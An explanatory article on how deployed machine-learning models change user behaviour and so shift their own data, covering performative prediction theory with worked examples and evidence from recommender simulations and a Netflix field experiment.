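# How deployed machine-learning models change user behaviour, and how that changes the conditions the models work in

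## What does it mean for a model to change the conditions it works in?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, credit scores, film recommendations and chatbots run on these models. Engineers train a model by running a large collection of past cases through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit those cases well. They then deploy the model, which means putting it into use with real people.

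The past cases date from before the model was available, so they show how people behaved without it. Once people have the model, they begin to act with it in mind. They send it different things, get used to what it can do, and leave different records. The model's arrival thus changes the conditions it works in, and it may fit the new conditions worse (or occasionally better) than the ones its makers planned for.

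The problem is older than chatbots. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) traces it across several kinds of product. Recommenders began in the 1990s as a help for people facing too many articles, songs and videos. They now run inside large platforms, where they affect what viewers come to like and what creators decide to make. Scoring tools for hiring and credit have changed how applicants act, and language models are the latest case. Dean and colleagues blame engineers' habit of training on a large fixed dataset, which contains no information about how the system will affect its surroundings. Deployment can then change the data in ways nobody foresaw.

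### Distributions, contexts and shifts

A data distribution describes how often each kind of input and outcome occurs in the data a model receives. For a mail server, it might include the facts that six in ten messages are junk and that most of the junk mentions money. Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, a note for a Stanford course, describes training as learning the distribution behind the examples to predict cases outside them. This works if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, an assumption Huyen considers wrong most of the time, partly because a finite training set seldom matches the real world and partly because the world changes.

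The distribution depends on who uses the model and for what, which designers call the context of use. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an international standard on usability, defines it as the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". For a machine-learning model, this means who uses it, what they ask of it, what they expect from it, and what they or others do with its outputs. Expectations are part of this context, and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary guide to AI risk from the US standards agency, recommends that developers document the types of users "along with their expectations" and keep doing so as the context changes.

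Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data the model receives in use. In practice, analysts look for it by comparing data from two periods, such as this week and a reference week. It takes two common forms.

Sometimes the frequency of each input x, written P(x), changes while the chance of each answer y given that input, written P(y|x), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the program's training data included no cartoons.

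In other cases, known as concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, so P(y|x) changes. In Huyen's example, someone who searched the web for "Wuhan" in 2019 probably wanted travel information, while someone who did so a year later probably wanted to read about the origin of COVID-19. Concept shift is the harder of the two to notice, because the inputs can look normal throughout. In the textbook's extreme case, every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog becomes a cat, and nobody could tell from the pictures alone.

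### Whose doing is it?

The terms covariate shift and concept shift describe what changed, while external shift and model-induced shift describe what caused the change. The deployed model causes model-induced shift, whereas external shift would have happened without the model.

A shop's recommender that works well all winter but keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas is an example of external shift, because the season would have changed with or without the recommender. The same textbook illustrates model-induced shift with a hypothetical lender whose model has learned that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay their loans and applicants in sneakers tend to default. The lender starts approving people by their footwear. Applicants find out, and soon they all wear Oxfords, though they are no more creditworthy than before.

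Either cause can produce either form of change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives examples from hospitals. An ageing population changes the mix of patients a model is used on, and no model causes that change. A system that sorts patients by urgency may also change who turns up and when, although a given symptom still points to the same illness. If a model flags patients who are likely to be readmitted, and the flag leads to follow-up care that keeps them at home, the model has changed the outcome that goes with the same patient record.

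These cases are easy to tell apart when we are told the cause, but a log, the running record of a deployed system's inputs and outputs, doesn't record causes. Suppose the lender's log shows the share of applicants in Oxfords rising from 30 to 80 per cent over a year. Applicants may have found out what the lender rewards, Oxfords may have come back into fashion, or a software update may have made "Oxfords" the default entry on the application form. Repayment records would not settle the question either, because in all three cases the Oxfords group now includes many people who would previously have counted as sneaker-wearers, and so it repays less reliably than it used to.

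The cause still matters because it determines the remedy. If a form is faulty, the lender needs to fix it. If fashion has changed, the lender can retrain the model on recent applicants and expect it to stay accurate for a while. If applicants are responding to the model, the retrained model will rely on some other visible trait, and applicants may well change that one too.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm when the data change but cannot distinguish a change the model caused from any other. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) treats finding the source of a change as a separate problem, called attribution. For example, if users become more active, the product may have attracted younger people, or people of every age may now behave differently. Errors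 in the data can also look like shift. Huyen thinks a large share of the apparent shift on dashboards comes from internal errors such as bugs and wrongly filled-in values. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, likewise start from the problem that a changed population and a broken data pipeline can produce the same observed shift.

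Dean and colleagues separate a user's internal state, such as tastes and attention, from the user's outputs, such as clicks and viewing time. A model-induced shift happens in the internal state first, but logs record only outputs, which is part of why the model's effect is hard to measure. To find out how much of a change the model caused, someone has to vary its behaviour on purpose and check whether the data change in response.

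It can be hard to tell whether a model has changed the conditions it works in, as an anecdote of Huyen's shows. A grocery company paid consultants to build a model that forecast how much of each item its shops would need. The model worked well at first, but a year later it was ordering too much of some goods, which expired, and too little of others, and eventually the company could no longer use it. Huyen uses the story to illustrate how models decay as the world changes. That may be the whole explanation, but the anecdote doesn't rule out that the model's own errors affected its data. A shop that orders too little of an item runs out, so its records show low sales even though customers wanted more. A forecast trained on those records would partly reflect the model's earlier mistakes.

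Performative prediction is the mathematical theory of models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict. Within this field, *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) observes that the model is rarely the only cause of a shift in real data or entirely uninvolved in it, since seasons, policies and markets change the data too. So the practical question about a given shift is usually how much of it the model caused.

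### The feedback loop, step by step

A model-induced shift usually leads to further changes through a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's outputs change people's behaviour and the changed behaviour reaches the model as input, ratings or training data. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) divides the loop into four steps: the model informs decisions, the decisions change the system, the changed system generates new data, and the new data change the model. Fybish and Susnjak use the term only for changes that reach a later round of training. The wider sense is more useful here because people can change what they send to a model even if it is never retrained.

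Huyen's simplest case is a music service that ranks song A slightly above song B. Listeners see A first and click on it more, the service treats the clicks as proof that A is better, and the gap widens. Gower-Winter and colleagues call a loop like this self-fulfilling. A self-defeating loop has the opposite effect, as when spammers stop sending whatever a filter catches. De Unánue and Sobrino, who write about government and public services, regard such drift as the inevitable result of using a model to make decisions. That is probably right for their cases but too strong as a general rule, since some predictions, such as weather forecasts, don't affect what they predict.

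The music service example involves only one kind of behaviour, clicking, but a product that people talk to involves more. A hypothetical writing assistant, for example, rewrites text according to a short instruction. Changes in its users' behaviour affect the model in three ways: through what they ask, how they judge the answers, and what data they leave behind.

Before launch, the team has no real requests to learn from. It pays contractors to invent some ("make this email more polite") and write good answers to them, then trains and tests the model on these examples. Most of the invented requests are about short emails. The model scores well on the tests, and the assistant goes live in January.

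Within weeks, users learn by trial what the assistant can do. It overruns word limits unless they come at the very start of the instruction, so users learn to put them there. This change in how people write requests is called prompt adaptation. Some users see the assistant do well on emails and then paste in a six-page report. Others find it unhelpful and leave, so their requests no longer appear in the log, which increasingly represents the people it suits. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) uses the term "sampling feedback loops" for loops that affect who is in the data.

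The model's conditions have now changed because users are making different requests. Suppose that in January, 80 per cent of requests are for emails and 20 per cent are for reports. Users give a thumbs-up to 90 per cent of the email answers and 60 per cent of the report answers, so overall approval is 84 per cent. By July, half of the requests are for reports. Even if users are as pleased with each kind of answer as before, overall approval falls to 75 per cent. The assistant is no worse at either task, but its score has dropped because people trust it with harder work.

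Judgement can change as well. Every user has an acceptance threshold, the quality an answer must reach before it counts as good enough, and experience with the assistant can move it. An email that seemed remarkable in January may seem merely adequate in July. Suppose the mix of requests had stayed at 80 to 20, but users had grown stricter and approved of 80 per cent of the email answers and 55 per cent of the report answers. Overall approval would again be 75 per cent. The team could tell this story from the previous one by counting emails and reports separately. It still could not tell whether users grew stricter because of the assistant or for some other reason. (Thresholds can fall too, if people come to depend on the tool and stop checking.)

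In the autumn the team trains a second version on the year's logs, so users now influence the model through the data they left. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes a typical log entry as three items: the user's task, the assistant's response, and the user's next message, which may or may not contain a reaction. If the next message is "shorter, please", it might apply to this email, to all emails, or to everything the user will ever write, and a team that trains on it has to decide which. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train directly on raw conversations, so users can influence a model without explicitly rating its responses.

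The second version of a model learns from people who had already adapted to the first. Their logs are full of requests with the word limit at the start, because the first version followed it only there. The second version may therefore still mishandle a limit that comes at the end. The team may not find out, since its experienced users stopped writing requests that way months ago, but new users will run into the problem on their first day.

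Meanwhile, the assistant's prose has spread through the offices that use it. Once everyone's emails are smooth, readers may stop taking smoothness as a sign of care, much as Oxfords stopped being a sign of creditworthiness. The assistant would then have changed what counts as a good answer to "make this email more polite". Users start adapting to the second version, and the cycle repeats.

The three routes take effect at different speeds. New kinds of request reach the model as soon as users send them, even if the model is frozen (kept unchanged by its makers). Stricter judgement lowers the scores of a frozen model's answers without changing the answers. The data people leave have no effect until somebody trains a model on them, which may be months later, when the behaviour they record is already out of date.

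### Expectations from elsewhere

A fourth influence is outside the team's control, because users of the writing assistant also use other products and bring along what they learned there. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen formulated the classic version of this idea for websites in 2000. *Jakob's Law of the Internet User Experience* says that people spend most of their time on other sites, so they expect yours to work like the ones they already know. Nielsen extends the law to AI-driven interaction. Strictly, the law covers how a product works, such as where the buttons are and what scrolling does. It is plausible that people also carry over a standard for how *good* an answer should be, but that needs to be measured.

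If users' expectations rise, their satisfaction can fall even if the product hasn't changed. The ISO standard defines satisfaction as the extent to which a person's responses to using a product meet that person's "needs and expectations", so it depends on the user's needs and expectations as well as the product, and the team controls only the product. Suppose a rival releases an assistant that remembers each customer's style. The following week, users of the hypothetical assistant start asking for "my usual tone", which it has no way of knowing, and they rate it lower when it gets the tone wrong. Like other changes, the new expectation shows up as new requests and lower ratings, and later as training data that contain both.

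For the team, this is external shift because it would have happened even if they had never launched their own assistant. The label fits less well in a wider view, because another company's deployed model raised the public's expectations.

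## How can the loop be described mathematically?

In the basic form of performative prediction, only the deployed model changes the data, so outside influences such as a rival's product are left out. The problem is to work out which model its makers should choose, given that effect.

*Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can affect the outcome and still be right. For example, a newspaper's forecast of a candidate's vote share might sway some voters. If the actual share never jumps as the forecast changes from 0 to 100 per cent, a graph of the actual share against the forecast must meet the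 line on which the two are equal, and the newspaper will be right if it prints the forecast at that point.

### Models and the data they produce

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, carried this idea over to models that make a separate prediction for each person and are seldom exactly right. Their notation has four main parts:

- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For the lender, one of them would be the weight the model gives to Oxford shoes.
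- z is a single case, made up of an input x and an outcome y.
- ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a penalty for how badly model θ predicts case z. A common choice is the squared difference between prediction and outcome.
- D(θ) is the data distribution that appears once model θ is in use. The rule D, which links every possible model to its distribution, is the distribution map.

Ordinary training assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption and judge a model by its performative risk:

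PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula. If the lender puts more weight on Oxfords, that changes both the score each applicant gets and what applicants wear.

This leads to two ideas of a good model. A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data it produces, so a team that retrained on those data would get the same model back. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which compares models by the loss each has on the data it produces itself.

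A team can check whether a model is stable by collecting data under it, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes. The team can't check whether the model is optimal this way, because it would need to know how every alternative would perform on data that don't exist until it launches that alternative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never contradict it, even if a better one exists.

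### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same maths could describe a hypothetical music service. X is +1 for listeners who tend to play jazz and −1 for the rest, in equal numbers. Y is 1 if a listener plays a jazz album the service offers. The service displays the album more prominently to people it expects to play it, so the prediction affects the outcome. The true chance that Y = 1 is 1/2 + μX + εθX, and the model predicts 1/2 + θX.

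Here μ is the difference in taste that would exist without the model, θ is the difference the model predicts, and ε is the strength of the model's effect on listeners. Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. Without the model's influence, 60 per cent of jazz listeners and 40 per cent of the others would play the album.

The first model has θ = 0, so it predicts 50 per cent for everybody. The data show 60 and 40 per cent, so retraining gives θ = 0.1. Deploying that model increases the real difference to 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.125, and the next retraining gives θ = 0.125. Further retraining gives 0.131 and then 0.133, where the process settles. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, and the only value this rule leaves unchanged is μ/(1 − ε), or 0.133.

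The optimal model minimises the performative risk, which under squared error is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². The minimum is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2.

| Model | θ | Prediction for jazz listeners | Their true rate once it is in use | Prediction error | Remaining uncertainty | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before launch | 0.100 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.0006 | 0.2344 | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 | 0.2322 | 0.2322 |
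| Optimal | 0.200 | 70% | 65% | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model has a lower risk than the stable model, even though it overstates the difference between the two groups and the stable model's predictions are exactly right on average. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) explains this by splitting the squared loss on a yes-or-no outcome into two parts: the squared gap between the prediction and the true rate, and the uncertainty that remains even when the true rate is known. That uncertainty is greatest when the rate is 50 per cent and shrinks as the rate approaches 0 or 100. Ordinary training can reduce only the gap, but a model that affects people can also reduce the uncertainty by pushing the rate towards 0 or 100 per cent. In the example, the optimal model's predictions are slightly wrong, but they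 make listeners easier to predict, and this lowers the loss by more than the error raises it.

This may not matter much with jazz albums, but suppose X = +1 marks a bank's high-risk borrowers and Y = 1 means default. A prediction of high risk brings a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. By the same arithmetic, the optimal model is then one under which 65 per cent of the high-risk group default, up from 60 per cent with no influence. Low-risk borrowers default less often than before, so the overall rate stays at one half, but the gap between the two groups' default rates widens and the bank's error score improves. The effect grows with ε. As ε approaches 0.4, the limit in this example, the optimal predictions approach 100 and 0 per cent, while the actual default rates approach only 80 and 20 per cent.

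So "optimal" here means only that the model has the lowest error. The loss function doesn't measure whether the model's effect on people is good.

### When does retraining settle down?

Retraining converged quickly in the example because listeners reacted weakly. The sensitivity ε, which measures how strongly users can react, is the most the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of soil, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of soil multiplied by how far it moves.

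Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model whenever ε < γ/β. γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. When γ is large, the best model has a clearly lower loss than nearby ones. β (beta) is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.

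The ratio matters because it limits how far each retraining can move the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε, so the slope of the loss moves by at most εβ and the best model for the new data moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below one, each retraining shifts the model less than the last, and the shifts shrink toward zero. In the music example, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε at 0.25, each round reduces the distance to the stable model to a quarter of what it was.

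Above the limit, retraining may still converge, but in some cases it never does. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example, which we can read as a traffic forecast. The model publishes one number between 0 and 1 for how congested a road will be. If the number is 1/2 or more, everyone stays away and the road is clear (0). If it is lower, everyone comes and the road is jammed (1). A model retrained on each day's result alternates between predicting 1 and 0 for ever, and is completely wrong every time. The best forecast is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4 instead of 1, but retraining on the resulting clear road would immediately change the forecast to 0. Simon's argument doesn't apply here either, because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches 1/2, instead of changing continuously.

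A stable model may still be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together if people react weakly and γ is large. A pricing example in *Performative Prediction made practical*, a 2026 post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, shows what can happen when γ is zero. In a version with invented numbers, a shop charges £10 and sells eight items a day, and each £1 increase reduces daily sales by two. If the shop treats demand as fixed, a higher price will appear to bring in more revenue while it still has sales. If it keeps raising the price in small steps, it ends up at £14, where it sells nothing. This price is stable because, with demand fixed at zero, every price brings in the same revenue. The best price is £7, which brings in £98 a day from 14 sales.

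It is hard to say how often the retraining condition holds in practice. A team can work out γ and β for simple models, since it chose the loss, but ε depends on how people respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on real credit records, using a formula to simulate how applicants adjust such things as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the simulated applicants were not very sensitive to the model and diverged when they were very sensitive. This agrees with the theorem, but the applicants' behaviour was an assumption. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no work that has recorded a real distribution map. Such a record would cover only the models somebody had deployed, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical.

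### Randomising between models

Jumps like the one on the road are common, because people often act on thresholds. A doctor may treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a certain level, so a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a patient is treated. This is why Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual assumption of weak, smooth effects "patently false in practice". Without that assumption, a stable model may not exist, or may be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one becomes "PPAD-hard" once εβ/γ exceeds one, even slightly. This puts the problem in the same class as finding equilibria in general games, for which nobody knows a fast method.

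A service can avoid this problem by choosing at random between models instead of relying on one. Suppose the traffic service tosses a coin each day to decide whether to publish 0.499 or 0.501. The road is jammed on half the days and clear on the rest. The average loss is about 0.251, and no fixed forecast would have scored better than 0.25 on those records, so the team has almost no reason to retrain. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), an earlier paper by Farina and Perdomo, showed that common methods of continual updating lead to such stable mixtures of models however people react. Their new method reaches such mixtures with far fewer deployments. They point out that this matters because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

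Their method needs a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, and the number of deployments grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. That could be manageable for a credit score with ten parameters, but the method is no use for a language model with billions, whose loss isn't convex anyway. It also doesn't, in general, find the *optimal* model. Farina and Perdomo note that every known method for finding it makes strong simplifying assumptions about the distribution map.

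### Predictions that come true and predictions that cancel themselves

A loop is self-fulfilling if ε is positive and self-defeating, or what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call self-negating, if ε is negative. In the music example ε is positive, so predicting a bigger difference makes the actual difference bigger.

Setting ε to −0.25 in the worked example gives the self-negating version. Retraining now produces 0.1, 0.075 and 0.081 before settling at 0.08, while the optimum is 0.067. The optimal model understates the difference between the groups because predicting the full difference would shrink it further. Tsoy and colleagues also find that the lowest-error model exaggerates differences under positive feedback and understates them under negative feedback. Both distortions keep people more predictable than predicting the true differences would.

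A self-negating prediction may be exactly what an institution wants. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe schools that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, some of those pupils graduate and the predictions turn out wrong. A team that looked only at prediction error would mark the system down for succeeding. (What such systems have achieved in real schools and hospitals is a matter for the next section.)

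### Effects that build up over time

The basic theory compares settled states. In it, people react to a model, the distribution becomes D(θ), and it stays there until the next launch. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the time the distribution takes to settle varies enormously. Traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may need years to work out what a lender rewards.

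Researchers describe the period when users are still adjusting by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next period's data depend on both the deployed model and the current data. In the worked example, suppose listeners move only halfway towards their new behaviour each month. At launch, when the model has not yet influenced them, the optimal model has a risk of 0.2500, no better than predicting 50 per cent for everyone, while the stable model has a risk of 0.2411. The optimal model first has the lower risk in the third month, at 0.2325 against 0.2333. A team that ran a one- or two-month trial would therefore pick the stable model.

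In one response that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, a team deploys a series of intermediate models, each suited to how far people have adapted. This works only if the team can simulate how people will adapt. If it has to learn from real deployments that each take years to settle, Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

### Learning, steering and performative power

A new model can achieve a lower performative risk by fitting current conditions better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing conditions in its favour, which they call steering. The music service's move from the stable model to the optimal one is pure steering. On data collected under the stable model, the optimal model has a higher risk than the stable one, 0.2367 against 0.2322. Once listeners have reacted to the optimal model, its risk falls to 0.2300. The move therefore adds 0.0044 to the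 risk through worse fit and removes 0.0067 by changing listeners' behaviour.

*Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure of how far a firm can steer people. Each action the firm could take at a given moment, such as changing a ranking or moving an advertisement, has an average effect, which is the difference between each participant's data and what they would have been without the action, averaged over all participants. The firm's performative power is the largest of these average effects. An outside investigator who measures the average effect of any one action therefore has a lower limit on the firm's power, without needing to know what the firm is trying to achieve.

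In a simple economic model, performative power is highest for a monopoly. It rises if the firm can personalise its predictions and falls if people have alternatives. Two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none, because users would switch rather than adapt. Real assistants are not perfectly interchangeable, but the result suggests that measuring each firm's power separately can miss their combined effect. Five competing assistants might each have little power over how people write, but together they could change it a great deal if they all favour the same smooth style.

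Fybish and Susnjak suggest that practitioners place each model on a grid by how strongly it can change its environment and how severe the changes would be, because a small effect on something serious may matter more than a large effect on something trivial.

### Changing people makes it harder to learn about them

A team usually has data on only some of the people its model will affect, such as early users or one region. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model trained on such a sample will work for everyone else when people in either group may react to it. They prove upper limits on the extra error, which rise with the share of the sample that changed in response to predictions. They describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. An employment office that sends more job seekers on training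 courses may help more of them, but it can then learn less from its records about how job seekers fare in general.

In the worst case, the sample and the population react to the model in opposite ways. For example, early users of a navigation app trust it and behave as it predicts, so the model looks excellent. The wider public then does the opposite of what the app predicts, and the team has no warning because the model's predictions had matched all the data it had collected.

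Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their limits with German labour-market records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3 per cent) had changed in at least one recorded feature two weeks later. If those changes were reactions to a model, then, with 95 per cent confidence, its error on the whole population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3. This is a wide margin, since predicting 50 per cent for everyone gives an error of 0.69. Ordinary sampling accounts for only 0.01 of the margin, and the 3 per cent who changed account for the rest. The 0.3 is a worst-case limit, and the actual difference may be far smaller. The records also do not show which changes a prediction caused, and people who have just lost a job may change in many ways without one.

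If both the sample and the population react, the first model, trained before anyone had reacted, has the tightest guarantee. Later rounds of data are still useful for measuring how many people change at each step, which helps predict how the wider population will respond. Despite its weaker guarantee, a retrained model may well do better in practice, particularly if the world has also changed for other reasons.

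### A fixed measure of error

All of these results allow the data to change but assume that the loss function ℓ stays the same. That assumption suits lending, where a default costs about the same whichever model predicted it, but it suits a writing assistant less well, because users decide what counts as a good answer and their standards change. A later section discusses how much they change.

A team could try to include users' rising standards in the theory by treating the user's rating as the outcome y. If the assistant itself made users stricter, that change would then be part of D(θ), like any other reaction. But standards also rise because of other companies' products, and the basic distribution map can't represent that. Perdomo and colleagues require the same model to produce the same distribution whenever a team deploys it. If a frozen assistant's ratings fall between January and July,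 the same θ has produced two different distributions, which violates this requirement.

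## What have recommenders, risk scores and clinical tools shown?

The feedback loop is easier to look for in recommenders, risk scores and hospital warning systems than in writing assistants, because they mostly predict outcomes with a fairly fixed meaning, such as an item being played, a loan being repaid or a patient dying. Researchers also began studying these systems well before chatbots became common.

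### Choosing from what is on offer

People can only choose items they know about, and on a large platform they mostly learn about them from the recommender. A log of their choices therefore partly reflects what the previous model showed them. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) reports that Jadidinejad and colleagues found a strong correlation between the model that was running when a log was collected and any new model trained or tested on that log. If the old model favoured popular items, the logged choices lean towards those items, and a new model that also favours them will score well on that log.

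Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, showed that ratings can mislead, as clicks can, even though people give them after trying the item. In their model, each person adds the site's score for each item to a preference that the site can't see, picks the item with the highest total, and then rates it.

In an invented example, Hotel A has a true score of 3.2 stars and Hotel B has 3.0. Guests add one star if the location suits them, and each hotel's location suits half of guests, independently of the other's. If the site first shows the true scores, guests pick B only when B's location suits them and A's doesn't, so everyone who stays at B gives it 4.0. A gets everyone else, including guests whom neither location suits, so its ratings average 3.87. The worse hotel now has the better rating. Once the site ranks B first, B gets the guests with no location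 preference. Its new ratings then average 3.67 while A's average 4.2, and A moves back up the ranking.

Schmit and Riquelme prove that when the gap in quality is small enough, as it is here, a fixed share of users keeps choosing wrongly no matter how much data the site collects. Assigning guests to hotels at random would remove the bias, but few guests would accept it. They also suggest asking people how an item compared with their expectations, which would remove private preference from the answer, but they leave it to others to test whether people can answer that question reliably.

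### Do recommenders make everyone's taste the same?

A biased log does more damage if every retraining adds to the bias. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney and colleagues, 2017), a widely cited early simulation study, suggested that this happens. As described in *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for rerunning such studies, simulated users chose items over 100 steps, and the recommender either trained once, after step 50, or retrained repeatedly on choices it had influenced. In the simulation, this feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike without making them better off.

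One simulation study found that recommenders made users more alike than an ideal recommender would, meaning one that always knows each user's true preferences. It paired each user with the user of most similar taste and measured how much the two had consumed in common. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) kept the simulation largely the same but measured similarity slightly differently, and the result reversed for two common kinds of algorithm, which now made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. This is possible because a perfect recommender would send people with the same taste to the same things. Whether recommenders make users more alike than the ideal therefore depends heavily on a choice of metric that few readers would notice.

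Later simulations are more realistic. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They simulated two further years, retraining the recommender every month. They tested eight algorithms and varied the adoption rate from 0 to 100 per cent. The adoption rate is the chance that a user takes an item from the recommended list instead of choosing alone.

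On the Amazon data, more adoption usually concentrated demand on fewer products. Barlacchi and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally and approaches 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales. Under the algorithm with the largest effect, the coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When they raised adoption from 20 to 80 per cent under the same algorithm, purchases of coffee, the most popular item in their example, rose 36 per cent, and purchases of electrical outlets fell 86 per cent. Changes were much milder on the Last.fm data, and one simple algorithm, which recommends items similar to those a user already has, spread listening towards niche artists. So the loop can concentrate or disperse demand, depending on the algorithm and the market.

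In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, individual users' consumption became less varied month after month within each run, with every algorithm and at every adoption rate. At the end of the two years, users who had followed more recommendations often had more varied consumption than those who had followed fewer. Their main claim is that this apparent gain in variety is an illusion produced by looking at a single moment.

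There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the simulated adoption rates include zero, so if variety fell at every rate, the recommender can't be the whole cause. When the simulated users chose alone, they drew 40 per cent of their options from their own past favourites, which would lead them to repeat themselves anyway. Second, the measure of variety is how evenly people spread their consumption over the items they have tried. A listener who has played two artists 50 times each has a Gini coefficient of 0. If that listener then tries ten new artists once each, the coefficient rises to 0.74. That counts as a large drop in variety on this measure, though most people would call it exploring.

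### The Netflix experiment

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day field experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers, run from February to April 2025. The control group, known as a holdback group, kept the recommender as it was before the experiment, while the other group received every improvement Netflix released during it. The improvements were routine, such as a new model architecture and different weights for plays and thumbs-up, and none was meant to promote less popular titles.

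Recommendations became less concentrated. Aridor and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the titles' squared shares, which is 1 if one title has the entire share and 0.01 if a hundred titles have equal shares. The index fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays. The top 5 per cent of titles lost share, nearly all of it to the middle of the popularity ranking. The bottom half's share barely changed.

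People also watched slightly more:

| Outcome | Change with the newer recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of first plays that came from a recommendation | +0.5% |

These effects are small, but the experiment covers only two months of tuning on a system that Netflix has been improving for twenty years. Aridor and colleagues estimate that the gain in viewing days was about a twentieth of what Netflix would lose by going back to the standard algorithm of ten years ago. The weekly estimates held steady or grew, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain the effects. Users finished more titles and gave more thumbs-up in total. The average title was about as good a match as before, or slightly worse on two measures, possibly because people were trying titles they would otherwise have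 skipped.

Aridor and colleagues attribute the shift to how recommenders handle films with few viewers, and therefore little data. A weak model recommends a hit that most people tolerate instead. A better model can identify the audience for a moderately popular film from the same data, but there is still too little data on an obscure film. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment does little to test it. Their formal model assumes that moderately popular films gain the most, and the results are consistent with that assumption. All the researchers worked for Netflix, which allowed them to run the experiment.

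This result doesn't necessarily contradict the simulations, because they tested a different change. Netflix users relied on recommendations slightly more and yet consumption spread out, but Aridor and colleagues were testing what happens when the algorithm gets better. Barlacchi and colleagues tested what happens when people follow more recommendations from a given algorithm. Both groups of Netflix users had a recommender throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without one. It also lasted only sixty days, compared with two simulated years, and a model trained on everybody's plays would carry the behaviour of one group into the recommendations of the other.

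The disagreement about individuals may be partly a matter of definition. Netflix users played a larger number of different titles, whereas the simulated users spread their consumption less evenly over the things they had tried, and one person could do both. Aridor and colleagues cite a 2020 field experiment on Spotify as evidence that personalisation spreads consumption across products, while Barlacchi and colleagues list the same experiment among studies in which recommendations reduced the variety of people's listening. Both can be right if each listener hears a narrower range of music but different listeners hear different music.

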